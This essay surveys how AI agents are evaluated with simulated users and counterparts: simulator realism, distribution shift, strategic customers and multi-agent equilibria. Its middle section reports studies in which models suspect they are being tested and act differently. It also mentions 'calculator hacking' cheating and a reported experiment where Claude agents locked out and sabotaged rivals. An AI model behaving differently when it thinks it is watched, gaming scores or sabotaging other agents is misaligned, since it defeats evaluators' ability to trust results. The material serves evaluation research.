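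Simulators' published scores are far below people's. *MIMESIS*, which uses a five-part version of the index without the ratings, reports 80.4 for the trained simulator Osim-8B, 80.2 for its own model and 76.7 for GPT-5.5, the best general model it tested. People score 91.8 on the same version. DeepSeek-V3.1's results from the original study work out to 76.4, so GPT-5.5 scores barely higher than a much older model, while models trained to simulate users score about four points higher.

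Other researchers now use the same human conversations as a reference. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), for example, compares its simulators with 483 of these conversations. Shared data makes results comparable, but researchers on several projects are therefore trying to match one set of mostly English-speaking Americans talking to one agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to test it.

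### Lower scores and better disguises

The comparison also tests Naous and colleagues' view that the lower success rate they measured with UserLM was the more realistic one. In τ-bench, UserLM also lowers the agent's success rate, but to below the rate with people. Its calibration error is larger than GPT-4o's, and it puts almost twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers in each message as people do. It sometimes opens the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

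Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rate to UserLM's difficulty in following complicated instructions. That seems right, and the difficulty comes partly from using UserLM for a job it was not trained to do. It learned to play chatbot users with a general aim, while a τ-bench customer has to remember order details and fallback options. UserLM may still simulate chatbot users realistically, but the result shows that a lower success rate can't be treated as a sign of realism.

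An attempt to fix a simulator by prompting also failed. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Customer's words that come in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
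| Uncertain messages | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages with a change of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt brought politeness and the timing of information closer to people's, but it overshot on uncertainty and made the outcomes less accurate. The experiment used only 50 tasks, so part of the rise in calibration error could be chance, and Zhou and colleagues rightly treat it as one small experiment. In Chen's sales conversations, changing the prompt removed most of the average error, so prompting can help. But nobody can tell whether a new prompt has helped without human conversations for comparison.

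Many developers use a simpler check and ask human judges to tell simulated users from real ones. In *TRACER* (2026), judges saw two conversations with the same user profile and had to pick the one with the real user. They were right over 98% of the time when a general language model played the simulated user, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when the developers used a model they had trained for this role. *SWE-Together* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated programmers. Judges mistook the simulated programmer for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements (95% interval 40.5–51.6%).

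Passing such a test is weak evidence that a simulator is good for evaluation. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared how well simulated users of search engines evaded a program trained to detect them with how accurately they ranked search systems. Across 48 cases the correlation was 0.09, which is close to zero. A much simpler measure, how closely simulated users matched people in how far down the results they clicked, had a correlation with ranking accuracy of 0.43 in absolute value, though that still explains less than a fifth of the variation. It makes sense that this measure works better, because which search system serves people well depends on where they click, and not on most of the signs that give a simulated user away.

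### Levels, rankings and kinds of failure

The evidence is against relying on a simulator alone to estimate an agent's level of success. Success was lower with people than with most general-purpose simulators, and higher than with the specially trained ones. An evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, such as ten points, because the error depends on the simulator and, in the 18-task study, also depended on who the customers were. A sample of human conversations can be used to correct the estimate statistically, but only for the agent and population in the sample.

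The real people in both studies were acting out someone else's problem from written instructions. Customers whose own headphones have broken already know what they want, so they may leave out fewer details than the participants did. They also have their own money at stake, so they may argue longer. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. Participants considered it a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures, and at best a partial success in 33% of those it counted as successes. The benchmark's scoring may still be right, because customers don't see the policy or the database, and a customer who gets a refund against the shop's rules will be pleased. But participants' ratings were almost the same for successes and failures, so a company that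 wants to know whether customers will be satisfied needs to ask them. Asking a simulator is a poor substitute, since GPT-5.1 rated the agent more human-like than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale.

Simulated users are best suited to ranking agents, because faults that affect every agent equally leave the order unchanged. Neither τ-bench study compared rankings from simulated and real users, because each had people talk to only one agent. The closest evidence comes from *EIBench* (2026), which ranks models by how well they help upset users. Its two simulators, from different developers, produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, but 0.82 and 0.70 with a ranking by human judges. The simulators therefore got the general order about right, but checking one against the other would have made the ranking look more reliable than it was.

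The simulators and the human judges also disagreed about which models were best. Both simulators ranked the judges' top two models in the middle, so anyone using the simulators to pick the best model would have passed over both. The developers suggest that people liked phrases such as "let's figure this out together", which had little effect on the simulators' rankings.

Rankings go wrong when a simulator's faults help some agents more than others. Suppose one refund agent asks good follow-up questions and another does not. Both succeed 80% of the time with a simulated customer who volunteers every detail, because no follow-up questions are needed. With real people who type three words at a time, the first agent might succeed 70% of the time and the second 55%.

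The kinds of failure differ noticeably between conversations with simulated users and those with real people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations from each group, matched for difficulty, and judged who had caused each failure.

| Cause of failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

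A developer who read only the failures with simulated users would spend most of the time on the agent's own mistakes. The failures with human users suggest that the time might be better spent making the agent notice when a customer has skipped part of a request or misunderstood a question. Some of those customer errors probably come from misreading the task sheet, which real customers don't have. Still, the failures found in simulation can be real. If an agent cancels the wrong booking after an ordinary request, the developer should fix it, however common such requests turn out to be. But simulation can't provide a complete list of failures or show which ones matter most.

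Zhou and colleagues, whose results are the least favourable to simulators, still defend their use for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models. They recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes every domain and both easy and hard cases, and reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same. They also recommend publishing behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately, as *UXBench Pro* (2026) does for its own tests of simulated users. Starting with simulators seems right, because a developer choosing between forty versions of an agent can't test each one with 450 people, and a mistake at that stage does little harm if people test the finalists.

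### Can agents tell that the user is simulated?

All of these comparisons assume that the agent treats simulated customers as it would treat real ones. If the agent recognises a test and becomes more careful, its score would be too high even if the simulator behaved exactly like real customers.

Simulated users differ from real people in many ways that an agent could notice. Human judges recognise general-purpose models playing users almost every time, and the detector that Meshi and colleagues trained on shopping conversations did nearly as well from the text alone. These findings don't show whether agents do notice, or whether noticing changes what they do.

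The best evidence on whether models suspect they are being tested comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. Across their experiments, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in these replayed conversations as in live use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. The cues that reveal a test therefore seem to lie in the artificial material, and using real users' messages mostly removes them.

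The replayed conversations also predicted how often a new model would misbehave, usually to within a factor of two to five. The largest error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common after release as predicted. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences in the technical environment, such as the tools, and found that using older messages from users mattered less. But their method tests only one reply at a time. A customer service agent has to be tested over a whole conversation, and once it gives a new reply, the recording has no customer response that fits.

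*Trilemma* (2026) reports 70 runs, with seven open-weight models, of a simulated office in which AI agents work for five fictional employees. In 23 runs, the agent working for an employee called Dan expressed doubt that the people or the world were real. For each of the other four employees, the agent did so in between 7 and 12 runs. The same models with the same kind of counterpart can thus be much more or less suspicious depending on their role, so a single rate of suspicion for a model would be misleading.

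*SayDo* (2026) examined whether language models controlling simulated robots respond differently to hazardous requests when they suspect a test. In runs with visible reasoning, the models seemed to suspect one in 19% of those that needed a single response and 6% of those where they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it did not. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

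This doesn't establish that suspicion made the models safer, because an obvious hazard may both look like a test and be easier to refuse. *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one run suspicion had the opposite effect. The model considered that refusing might be the correct answer, decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid in the evaluation, and poured it. All such counts also depend on what models write in their reasoning, and the GPT models in the study showed theirs too rarely to support any conclusion.

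None of these experiments tested whether a customer service agent can tell a simulated customer from a real one and whether it treats them differently. Zhou and colleagues already have data that could be used to test this, with human and simulated conversations for the same 165 tasks. A researcher could stop both conversations for a task at the same point, ask the agent whether each customer is real, and separately let it choose its next action. The researcher could then rewrite the simulated messages in a human participant's style, without changing the information in them, to see whether the agent's choice depends on what the customer has told it or on how artificial the customer sounds.

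## What happens when counterparts change or adapt?

Companies mostly use counterpart models to test unreleased agents, with the models standing in for customers who have not yet used those agents. A simulator that gives the right success rate for this year's agent and customers may therefore be wrong about next year's. Researchers have measured how accurate some simulators remain with new users or a new assistant. Most of the evidence on cases where the agent itself changes who uses it and what they try comes from theory and simulation.

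### Training with one user and testing with another

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small language model as assistants, changing only the simulated user in each copy's training. The user had a general aim, such as shortening a text, and talked to the assistant for up to five turns. Two other language models, which were given the aim, scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant to raise that score. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

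The same 14-billion-parameter model played four kinds of user:

- The basic prompted user had only an aim and instructions to behave like a person.
- The second user opened with a real person's first message from WildChat and then continued as the basic one did.
- The third also had a randomly chosen persona, such as someone impatient or someone who types carelessly.
- The fitted user had learned from the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, much as UserLM did. It also opened with a real message.

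Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two unnamed assistants side by side. Each person picked the better reply at every turn, for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from that reply.

| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic prompted user, against starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
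| Trained with fitted user, against starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fitted user, against trained with basic prompted user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Practice with the fitted user produced a modest but clear gain, whereas people could detect no difference after practice with the prompted user. But the two users differed in both their opening messages and their later ones, and the human study left out the better prompted users.

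Results for all four simulated users are available on WildBench, a benchmark in which the assistant writes the next reply in 1,024 real WildChat conversations. The assistant trained with the basic prompted user beat the starting assistant in 55.4% of comparisons. Adding real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and adding personas as well raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the fitted user won 68.4%, so better prompting closed almost half of the gap between the basic prompted user and the fitted one. Using a more capable language model to play the user with personas did not clearly improve the assistant further, whereas using a larger fitted user did. Unlike the human study, WildBench somewhat favours the fitted user, because both are based on WildChat.

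### A user from a later period

Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants with simulated users they had not practised with. One of these came from a later set of WildChat conversations. The first set ran from April 2023 to May 2024 and contained conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, while about 90% of the conversations in the later set were with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini. The table gives the average score out of 100 for four of the assistants.

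| User in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with basic prompted user | Trained with personas | Trained with fitted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Prompted, with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fitted to later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the basic prompted user would have found the three trained assistants about equally good. With the later fitted user, the best and worst are almost ten points apart. The assistant trained with the fitted user also extends its lead over the one trained with personas, from 2.2 points with the first fitted user to 6.0 with the later one.

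This is encouraging for fitted models, since the people, the period and the assistants they talked to had all changed. But both fitted users came from the same website and training method, so they may share faults that favour an assistant trained with either of them.

The assistant trained with the fitted user outperformed the one trained with a prompted user. When the fitted user played the customer in the test, this lead grew at later turns, so a short test would have missed part of it. When the prompted user played the customer, the lead stayed about the same throughout.

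### What training can show about evaluation

Training tests a simulator more severely than evaluation does, because an assistant can learn over 100,000 conversations to exploit anything that the simulator accepts and the judges reward. An agent developed elsewhere has had no such opportunity, so the prompted user that failed in training might still rank such agents fairly. The risk returns if a developer tries forty versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest simulated score, because this selection is a mild form of training on the simulator.

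A practice partner can be useful without being accurate. In Overcooked, agents learned to work with people partly by practising with untrained partners that moved more or less at random, although no person plays like that. The 58% therefore shows that the fitted user was useful in training, but not that its scores are right.

The cross-simulator scores allow a rough check of that, and the result is less favourable. People saw no improvement in the assistant trained with the basic prompted user. Tests with the prompted user showed a gain of 20 points over the starting assistant, and tests with the fitted user still showed a gain of 12, so the fitted user left most of the false gain in place. The judges may explain this more than the simulated users do, because the same two models supplied the scores in training and in these tests. The people also did only writing tasks, while the simulated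 users had all kinds of aims. Still, replacing the simulated user will not fix an evaluation if the agent has learned to produce what the judge scores highly.

Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their fitted user may also become unrealistic when a changed assistant leads it into situations the records don't cover. They suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But such a test can't reward an agent for asking a question that only helps five turns later.

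### Shoppers with a worse assistant

To test whether a simulator copes with an unfamiliar agent, an evaluator needs people who have used that agent too. In ConvApparel, Meshi and colleagues had 897 people shop for clothes and randomly assigned each shopping task to a good assistant (80% of the time) or a bad one. Because the assignment was random, differences in the shoppers' behaviour should come from the assistant and not from who used it. The average rate of reported frustration was 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one. Shoppers were also about 11% less likely to find something they would buy with the bad assistant, although that difference could be due to chance.

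Meshi and colleagues took the simulators that had been fitted to the good assistant's conversations, by fine-tuning or through examples, and measured how closely they matched people who used the bad assistant. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The last column of the table compares two groups of real shoppers who used the good assistant, as a rough guide to how much people differ by chance.

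| Behaviour | Prompted | Given examples | Fine-tuned | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Words written | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Stating a preference | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Rejecting a recommendation | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The prompted simulator was the furthest from people on all five measures. In a summary for Google Research, Meshi and Goldman say it stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. The fine-tuned simulator accepted recommendations about as often as people did, but its conversation lengths were still far from theirs. Conversation length matters in an evaluation because a customer who leaves at the wrong moment can turn a success into a failure.

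On eight of the eleven measures, the fine-tuned simulator was closer to people than the one with examples, although the paper's text swaps the two simulators when it reports this result. The reverse experiment also worked. On nine of the eleven measures, a simulator whose examples came only from the bad assistant was closer to people using the good assistant than the prompted simulator was.

Meshi and colleagues also fine-tuned a simulator on conversations with both assistants. With the bad assistant, this simulator should have done at least as well as the one that had never encountered that assistant, but it behaved less like people on eight of the eleven measures. Chance differences between training runs may therefore be large, which is a reason for caution about how much the fitted simulators had learned.

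The evidence on frustration is weaker than the evidence on length, because a language model rated the simulated shoppers' frustration, and its ratings of real shoppers correlated at only about 0.17 with what those shoppers reported. Human observers did no better. More importantly for evaluation, the experiment compared behaviour rather than the assistants' scores. The same data could show whether a simulator fitted to one assistant correctly predicts how much worse the other will do.

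### When the agent changes its own counterparts

A fixed σ gives the customer's response to each history, so it can represent a customer who becomes annoyed after a bad reply. But if a customer has heard before the conversation that the agent pays out easily, the customer's policy depends on the agent's policy π and has to be written as σ(π).

A log from the old agent, π₀, tells the shop about σ(π₀). If the shop tests a new agent, π₁, with a model fitted to that log, it estimates J(π₁, σ(π₀)). The actual change after release has two parts:

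J(π₁, σ(π₁)) − J(π₀, σ(π₀)) = [J(π₁, σ(π₀)) − J(π₀, σ(π₀))] + [J(π₁, σ(π₁)) − J(π₁, σ(π₀))]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the agent while the customers stay the same, and the second is the effect of the customers' reaction. Suppose the refund shop now uses the cautious agent from the earlier example, and 80% of its customers are cooperative, 15% terse and 5% strategic. If it switches to the original agent, customers learn that false stories work, and the strategic share rises to 20% while the cooperative share falls to 65%.

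| Agent | Customers the cautious agent attracts | Customers the original agent attracts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 68% |
| Cautious | 77.5% | 74.5% |

The log contains the customers in the first column, so the original agent looks 2.5 points better. After the switch, the customers' reaction takes away 12 points, leaving the shop 9.5 points worse off. More conversations from the old log would only make the shop more confident in the 2.5-point estimate.

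In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that past statistical patterns cannot reliably predict the effect of a new policy if people's decisions depend on that policy. This is known as the Lucas critique. For example, past data seemed to show that higher inflation went with lower unemployment, and some economists treated this as a trade-off that governments could use. But people set wages and prices partly according to the inflation they expect, so a government that deliberately raises inflation also changes the behaviour that produced the pattern. People's goals and costs may be more stable than their behaviour, which is a reason to model the goals and costs instead.

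Performative prediction expresses the same dependence as a loss to minimise:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on a case z, and the model's parameters θ appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the cases. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower PR. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the cases it produces. Developers can look for a stable model by repeatedly deploying, collecting new data and retraining, but the guarantees that this works require the cases to change smoothly as the model changes.

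In the refund example, this process never settles. The original agent scores higher with the cautious agent's customers, so the shop switches to it. The customers then change, the cautious agent scores higher, and the shop switches back. Yet when each agent is scored with the customers it attracts, the cautious one scores 77.5% and the original 68%.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, prove a limit on how much worse a model can do once people respond to it:

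error after release ≤ error before release + λ + ½d

λ is the lowest total error that any single model could have on the old and new populations together. The term ½d is the most that the change of population can alter how often two models disagree. The bound explains why test results hold up when people's responses are small. It can't certify a new agent by itself, because calculating λ and d requires data from the new population, which exists only after release.

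Adaptation can be beneficial. Chen and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who sees that a bank's model penalises debt more than it rewards savings, and so uses savings to pay off debt. This may make the applicant a safer borrower as well as raising their score. Similarly, customers seeking refunds could learn that giving the order number first saves time. A test that models only harmful reactions would miss these benefits.

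### Estimating reactions from old records

An evaluator who follows Lucas's reasoning will try to learn what customers want and how much they mind the effort of getting it, then work out how they would respond to a new agent. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) does this for decisions such as loans. Off-policy evaluation means using records of an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do.

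In one setting, a bank that refuses an applicant suggests several changes, such as paying off some debt, and states the chance of approval after each. The applicant makes one of these changes and reapplies, or does nothing. The bank records the applicant's details before and after the change, the suggestions, both decisions and the resulting profit. The earlier details are essential because two applicants with the same savings today may have started from very different positions and would respond differently to another policy.

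Vo and colleagues assume that an applicant whose original details are x₀ chooses the option x with the largest value of

π(x) − α · d(x, x₀)

where π(x) is the chance of approval, d is the effort required and α is how much that applicant minds effort. The bank knows d but not α. The logarithm of α follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on the applicant's original details.

Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of approval with no change, 50% after a change that takes one unit of effort, and 70% after one that takes three, and each unit of effort lowers an option's value to the applicant by α. If the applicant chooses the middle option, it must be better than doing nothing, so 0.5 − α > 0.2 and α is below 0.3. It must also be better than the larger change, so 0.5 − α > 0.7 − 3α and α is above 0.1. Each choice gives an interval for α, and maximum likelihood finds the distribution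 that best fits all the intervals, as it did for the bargaining thresholds in GLEE.

The fitted distribution then predicts choices under a new policy. If the chances become 20%, 30% and 80%, this applicant will make the larger change if α is below 0.2 and do nothing if it is above. Either way, they will not choose the middle option, which is the only choice the log records for them.

To estimate the new policy's value, Vo and colleagues combine predictions with corrections from the records:

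V = Σ p₁(path) · μ(path) + (1/m) · Σ [p₁(pathᵢ) / p₀(pathᵢ)] · (yᵢ − μ(pathᵢ))

A path consists of an applicant's original details, the first decision, the details after any change and the final decision. Its estimated probability is p₁ under the new policy and p₀ under the old one. In the second sum, these probabilities are conditional on the original details. The predicted profit is μ, and the actual profit from applicant i is yᵢ. The first sum is a prediction, and the second corrects it using importance-weighted prediction errors for m real applicants.

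The estimator is called doubly robust because it approaches the true value if either the profit predictions become accurate as data accumulate or every path possible under the new policy was also possible under the old one. But both parts of the formula use the model of how applicants respond, so neither condition protects against errors in that model. In a simulation, Vo and colleagues put the wrong values into the distribution of α, and the estimate stayed wrong even as the number of applicants rose from 1,000 to 11,000.

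They also added 1,000 applicants who sometimes ignored the suggestions and changed their details at random. The bias from these applicants shrank as the dataset grew, but only because their number stayed at 1,000 while the number of others increased. A real bank has no reason to expect the share of unpredictable applicants to fall as it collects more records. The estimation also discards these applicants' random choices. This makes the remaining sample unrepresentative, because people with a stronger dislike of effort are more likely to ignore the suggestions.

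The study simulates all responses, even in the test based on a German credit dataset. The applicants' details in that test come from real records or imitate them, but their reactions come from the same kind of model that the method assumes. The results therefore show that the method works if people behave as assumed, but not whether people behave that way. For a refund agent, the closest use would be a case where customers choose from a fixed menu, such as sending a photo, accepting store credit or dropping the claim. Customers who can write anything have far more options than the method allows for.

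### Optimal strategies that lost

Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, describes how an agent performed against live opponents in a competition. The agent used a standard solution from game theory for each kind of game, and a language model wrote its messages.

In the persuasion game, a seller offers a product at a fixed price in each round. The product is good with probability p. A good one is worth v to the buyer and a bad one is worth u. Only the seller knows the quality. The theory tells the seller to recommend every good product and to bluff about bad ones with probability

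q = p(v − price) / [(1 − p)(price − u)]

With p = 0.5, v = 15, u = 0 and a price of 10, q is 0.5. A recommended product is good two times out of three and worth 10 on average, which is just enough for the buyer to accept. The seller makes a sale in 75% of rounds, compared with 50% for an honest seller.

This assumes that the buyer judges each round separately. Many live buyers remembered earlier rounds, and one discovered bluff could stop them from buying for the rest of the game. In the example, a buyer who leaves after the first bad purchase makes about three purchases on average, while an honest seller would make ten sales over 20 rounds. Arnold limited bluffing in the first three rounds and stopped it after three refusals in a row. A seller that never bluffed did no better overall in replays of completed games.

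As a buyer, the agent made the opposite mistake by occasionally giving dishonest sellers another chance, in case an early bad product had been bad luck. In 102 live games, only 4.2% of these second-chance purchases were good, compared with 76.3% of purchases from sellers it trusted.

The bargaining agent could also be misled by a single offer. In theory, the player making an offer should demand

(1 − δ_opp) / (1 − δ_me · δ_opp)

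of the pot, where each δ is the share of a payoff's value that a player keeps after one round's delay. One erratic offer moved the agent's estimate of δ_opp from 0.819 to 0.92. If its own δ was 0.9, the formula's demand would fall from 69% of the pot to 47%. Arnold made the agent change its estimates more slowly, which reduced the average error against a rational simulated opponent from 0.053 to 0.023 after three offers.

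The theory had left out these opponents, who had not necessarily changed. This omission has the same effect on an evaluation as a change in opponents after release, because a guarantee that covers only buyers without memory may not hold for buyers who remember.

Arnold's later tests show how hard it is to fill such gaps. The tests used 11 types of synthetic opponent, including several that Arnold had added after meeting similar ones in live games. Removing the part of the agent that tracked trust raised its average persuasion score in these tests from 0.269 to 0.312. Arnold kept that part to protect against deceptive sellers in live games, although nobody has measured how much it helped there. The agent finished 55th of 198 teams, so the repairs did not make it one of the strongest.

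### How the approaches fail

The approaches break down in different ways, and the evidence for each is uneven.

| Approach | What goes wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted simulator | It stays patient when the agent gets worse | Measured with one pair of shopping assistants |
| Learned response model | It guesses where the records have nothing relevant | Behaviour measured with the same pair; the effect on an agent's score is argued |
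| Adversarial search | Attackers adapt to the new defence | Measured in Go; argued for customer service |
| Varied partners | New partners differ from the known ones | Measured in rock–paper–scissors |
| Set around a fitted model | Counterparts move further than the chosen radius | Follows from the definition; nobody has tested a radius on real customers |
| Model of goals and costs | People weigh costs differently from the model | Measured only with simulated people |

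A fitted model can fail without any obvious sign. Its messages are just as fluent in situations missing from its data, it still fits the old log well, and the interval around the simulated score stays narrow. One precaution is to fit the model to the first nine months of records and test it on the last three. A stronger one is to fit it to conversations with a retired agent and check whether it predicts the current agent's score, which the company already knows. A model that passes either test may still fail after the next change, which may not resemble the last.

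A worst-case value at least comes with a condition that the company can monitor. If the refund agent's 62% holds only when at most 20% of customers are strategic and at most 30% are terse, a monthly count will show when the guarantee no longer applies. But the count works only for tactics that the company recognises. The guarantee can also fail while the shares stay within their limits, because the agent may do worse with a type of customer than it did in the test.

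The most direct way to measure σ(π) is to assign people to different agents at random. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) randomly assigned 2,059 people to one of three image-generation systems, without telling them which, and asked them to reproduce a picture. Differences between the groups' prompts could be attributed to the systems. A shop could divide its customers in the same way, but it would miss reactions that spread from one group to the other. If a customer with the new agent posts a false story that worked on it to a forum, customers in both groups will read it. To measure that reaction, the shop would have to introduce the new agent in some countries and not others, and wait long enough for the news to travel.

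## When several counterparts respond to one another

Counterparts can react to one another as well as to the agent being tested. For example, customers may copy a false story from a forum, sellers may watch each other's prices, and AI agents may read each other's code. Testing an agent with one counterpart at a time can't show what the counterparts will do together, even if the test uses a varied set of partners or an optimised adversary.

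A group of counterparts can also settle into different stable patterns even when the agent stays the same. Game theorists call a pattern an equilibrium if no player can gain by being the only one to change behaviour. Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium a group ends up in.

### Two sellers and two stable prices

Suppose a company's buying agent orders 10 units from two sellers, who each quote a low or a high price. At the low price, the agent and the seller each gain 1 per unit. At the high price, the agent gains 0.2 per unit and the seller gains 1.8. If the quotes are equal, the agent splits the order evenly. Otherwise, it buys 8 units from the cheaper seller and 2 from the other, to keep both as suppliers.

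| Quotes | Sellers' profits | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 5 each | 10 |
| One low, one high | 8 for the low quote, 3.6 for the high one | 8.4 |
| Both high | 9 each | 2 |

When both prices are low, a seller who raises the price alone earns 3.6 instead of 5. When both are high, a seller who cuts the price alone earns 8 instead of 9. Both patterns are therefore equilibria, and they are worth 10 and 2 to the agent. (In a third equilibrium both sellers choose at random, but it is unstable.)

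A simulation's result depends on which equilibrium its sellers happen to reach. Suppose the simulated sellers start by quoting at random and learn from their profits. A low quote earns 6.5 on average against a rival who quotes low half the time, while a high quote earns 6.3, so both sellers drift towards low prices and the agent gains 10. Repeating the simulation gives 10 again. Real sellers who have charged high prices for years would start from the other equilibrium, and the agent would gain 2.

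Separate records of each seller would not be enough to work out the agent's average gain either. If each seller quotes low half the time, the agent gains 7.2 on average when the sellers choose independently, but only 6 when their quotes always match.

Language-model agents can also reach different outcomes from the same start. Anthropic had three copies of one model convert the same program into three different programming languages. Only one version could run, and the agents did not know about each other. According to 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model. The conflicts ended in four ways: one agent locked the others out, the rivals gave up, the agents agreed a truce, or the conflict petered out. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, so a single run of that model would usually have shown its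 typical outcome. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might add up to unwanted results for the group.

*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes two experiments with language-model agents. In the first, agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as their partner. They settled on shared names, and a group could strongly prefer one name even when no agent did so individually. In the second, agents set prices, and small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how far prices rose. An evaluator who rewords a simulator's instructions may therefore unintentionally change which outcome the group reaches.

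### The worst stable outcome

Zhao, Trott and colleagues, in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2023), score a policy by the worst equilibrium it could lead to. If σ is now the joint behaviour of all the counterparts, and X(π) is the set of joint behaviours that would be stable when the agent follows policy π, they look for the policy that achieves

max over π of [ min J(π, σ) over all σ in X(π) ]

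An evaluator with a finished agent needs only the minimum inside the brackets. This minimum is less pessimistic than the worst case over all behaviour because it excludes counterparts who would hurt themselves just to hurt the agent.

The buying agent's minimum is 2. A second agent might give the whole order to the cheaper seller. When both prices are high, a seller who cuts the price would then earn 10 instead of 9, so high prices are no longer stable. Low prices are the only equilibrium, and the second agent's minimum is 10. A simulation that always settled on low prices would have given the two agents the same score.

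Zhao and colleagues use a broad definition of stability, the coarse correlated equilibrium. Imagine that the counterparts follow a shared signal, such as a coin toss or an industry newsletter. The pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no counterpart would do better, on average, by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and always take one fixed action while the others carry on. In symbols, for every counterpart i and every fixed action b,

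E[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)]

Here a is a set of actions drawn from the pattern, one for each counterpart; a₋ᵢ is the same set without counterpart i's action; and uᵢ is i's payoff.

If the two original sellers toss a coin to decide whether both quote low or both quote high, each earns 7 on average. A seller would earn 6.5 by always quoting low and 6.3 by always quoting high, so the coin toss passes the test, and the agent gains 6. The broad definition suits counterparts that learn from experience. If each learns well enough to match its best fixed action in the long run, their average behaviour approaches the set of behaviours that meet the definition, even if they never settle on a single pair of prices.

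### Why the worst equilibrium is hard to find

With two sellers, the evaluator has four combinations of quotes to consider. With 20 sellers and ten possible prices, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and a pattern can give each a different probability. Simulated learning finds some equilibrium fairly easily, but finding the worst one is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it in a practical time for every such game unless P = NP. Zhao and colleagues also cite a proof that even finding an equilibrium worse than the most favourable one can be NP-hard. If a simulation keeps finding favourable equilibria, it may therefore be hard to find a worse one.

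The task becomes manageable in what theorists call smooth games, where there is a limit to how much the players' choices can hurt one another. If cᵢ is a player's cost and C the total cost, a game is smooth if there are numbers λ and μ such that, for any two patterns x and x*,

Σ E[cᵢ(x*ᵢ, x₋ᵢ)] ≤ λ · E[C(x*)] + μ · E[C(x)]

The left side adds up each player's cost if it alone switched from x to its part in x*. If x is an equilibrium, nobody gains by switching, so the total cost of x is at most the left side. Rearranging shows that the total cost of any equilibrium is at most λ/(1 − μ) times that of the best plan. Theorists call this ratio the robust price of anarchy, ρ.

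Zhao and colleagues prove that in such games an algorithm can quickly find an approximate equilibrium that does at least 1/ρ as much harm to the agent as the worst one, apart from a small error. Their ρ also accounts for a modified game in which every counterpart aims to harm the agent. For traffic games in which the delay on each road rises in proportion to the number of drivers, 1/ρ is 0.4. If the search finds an equilibrium that delays the agent by 40 minutes, the worst one therefore delays it by no more than about 100. An ordinary adversarial search provides no such limit. But checking whether a game is smooth requires a formula for every player's losses, which conversations rarely have.

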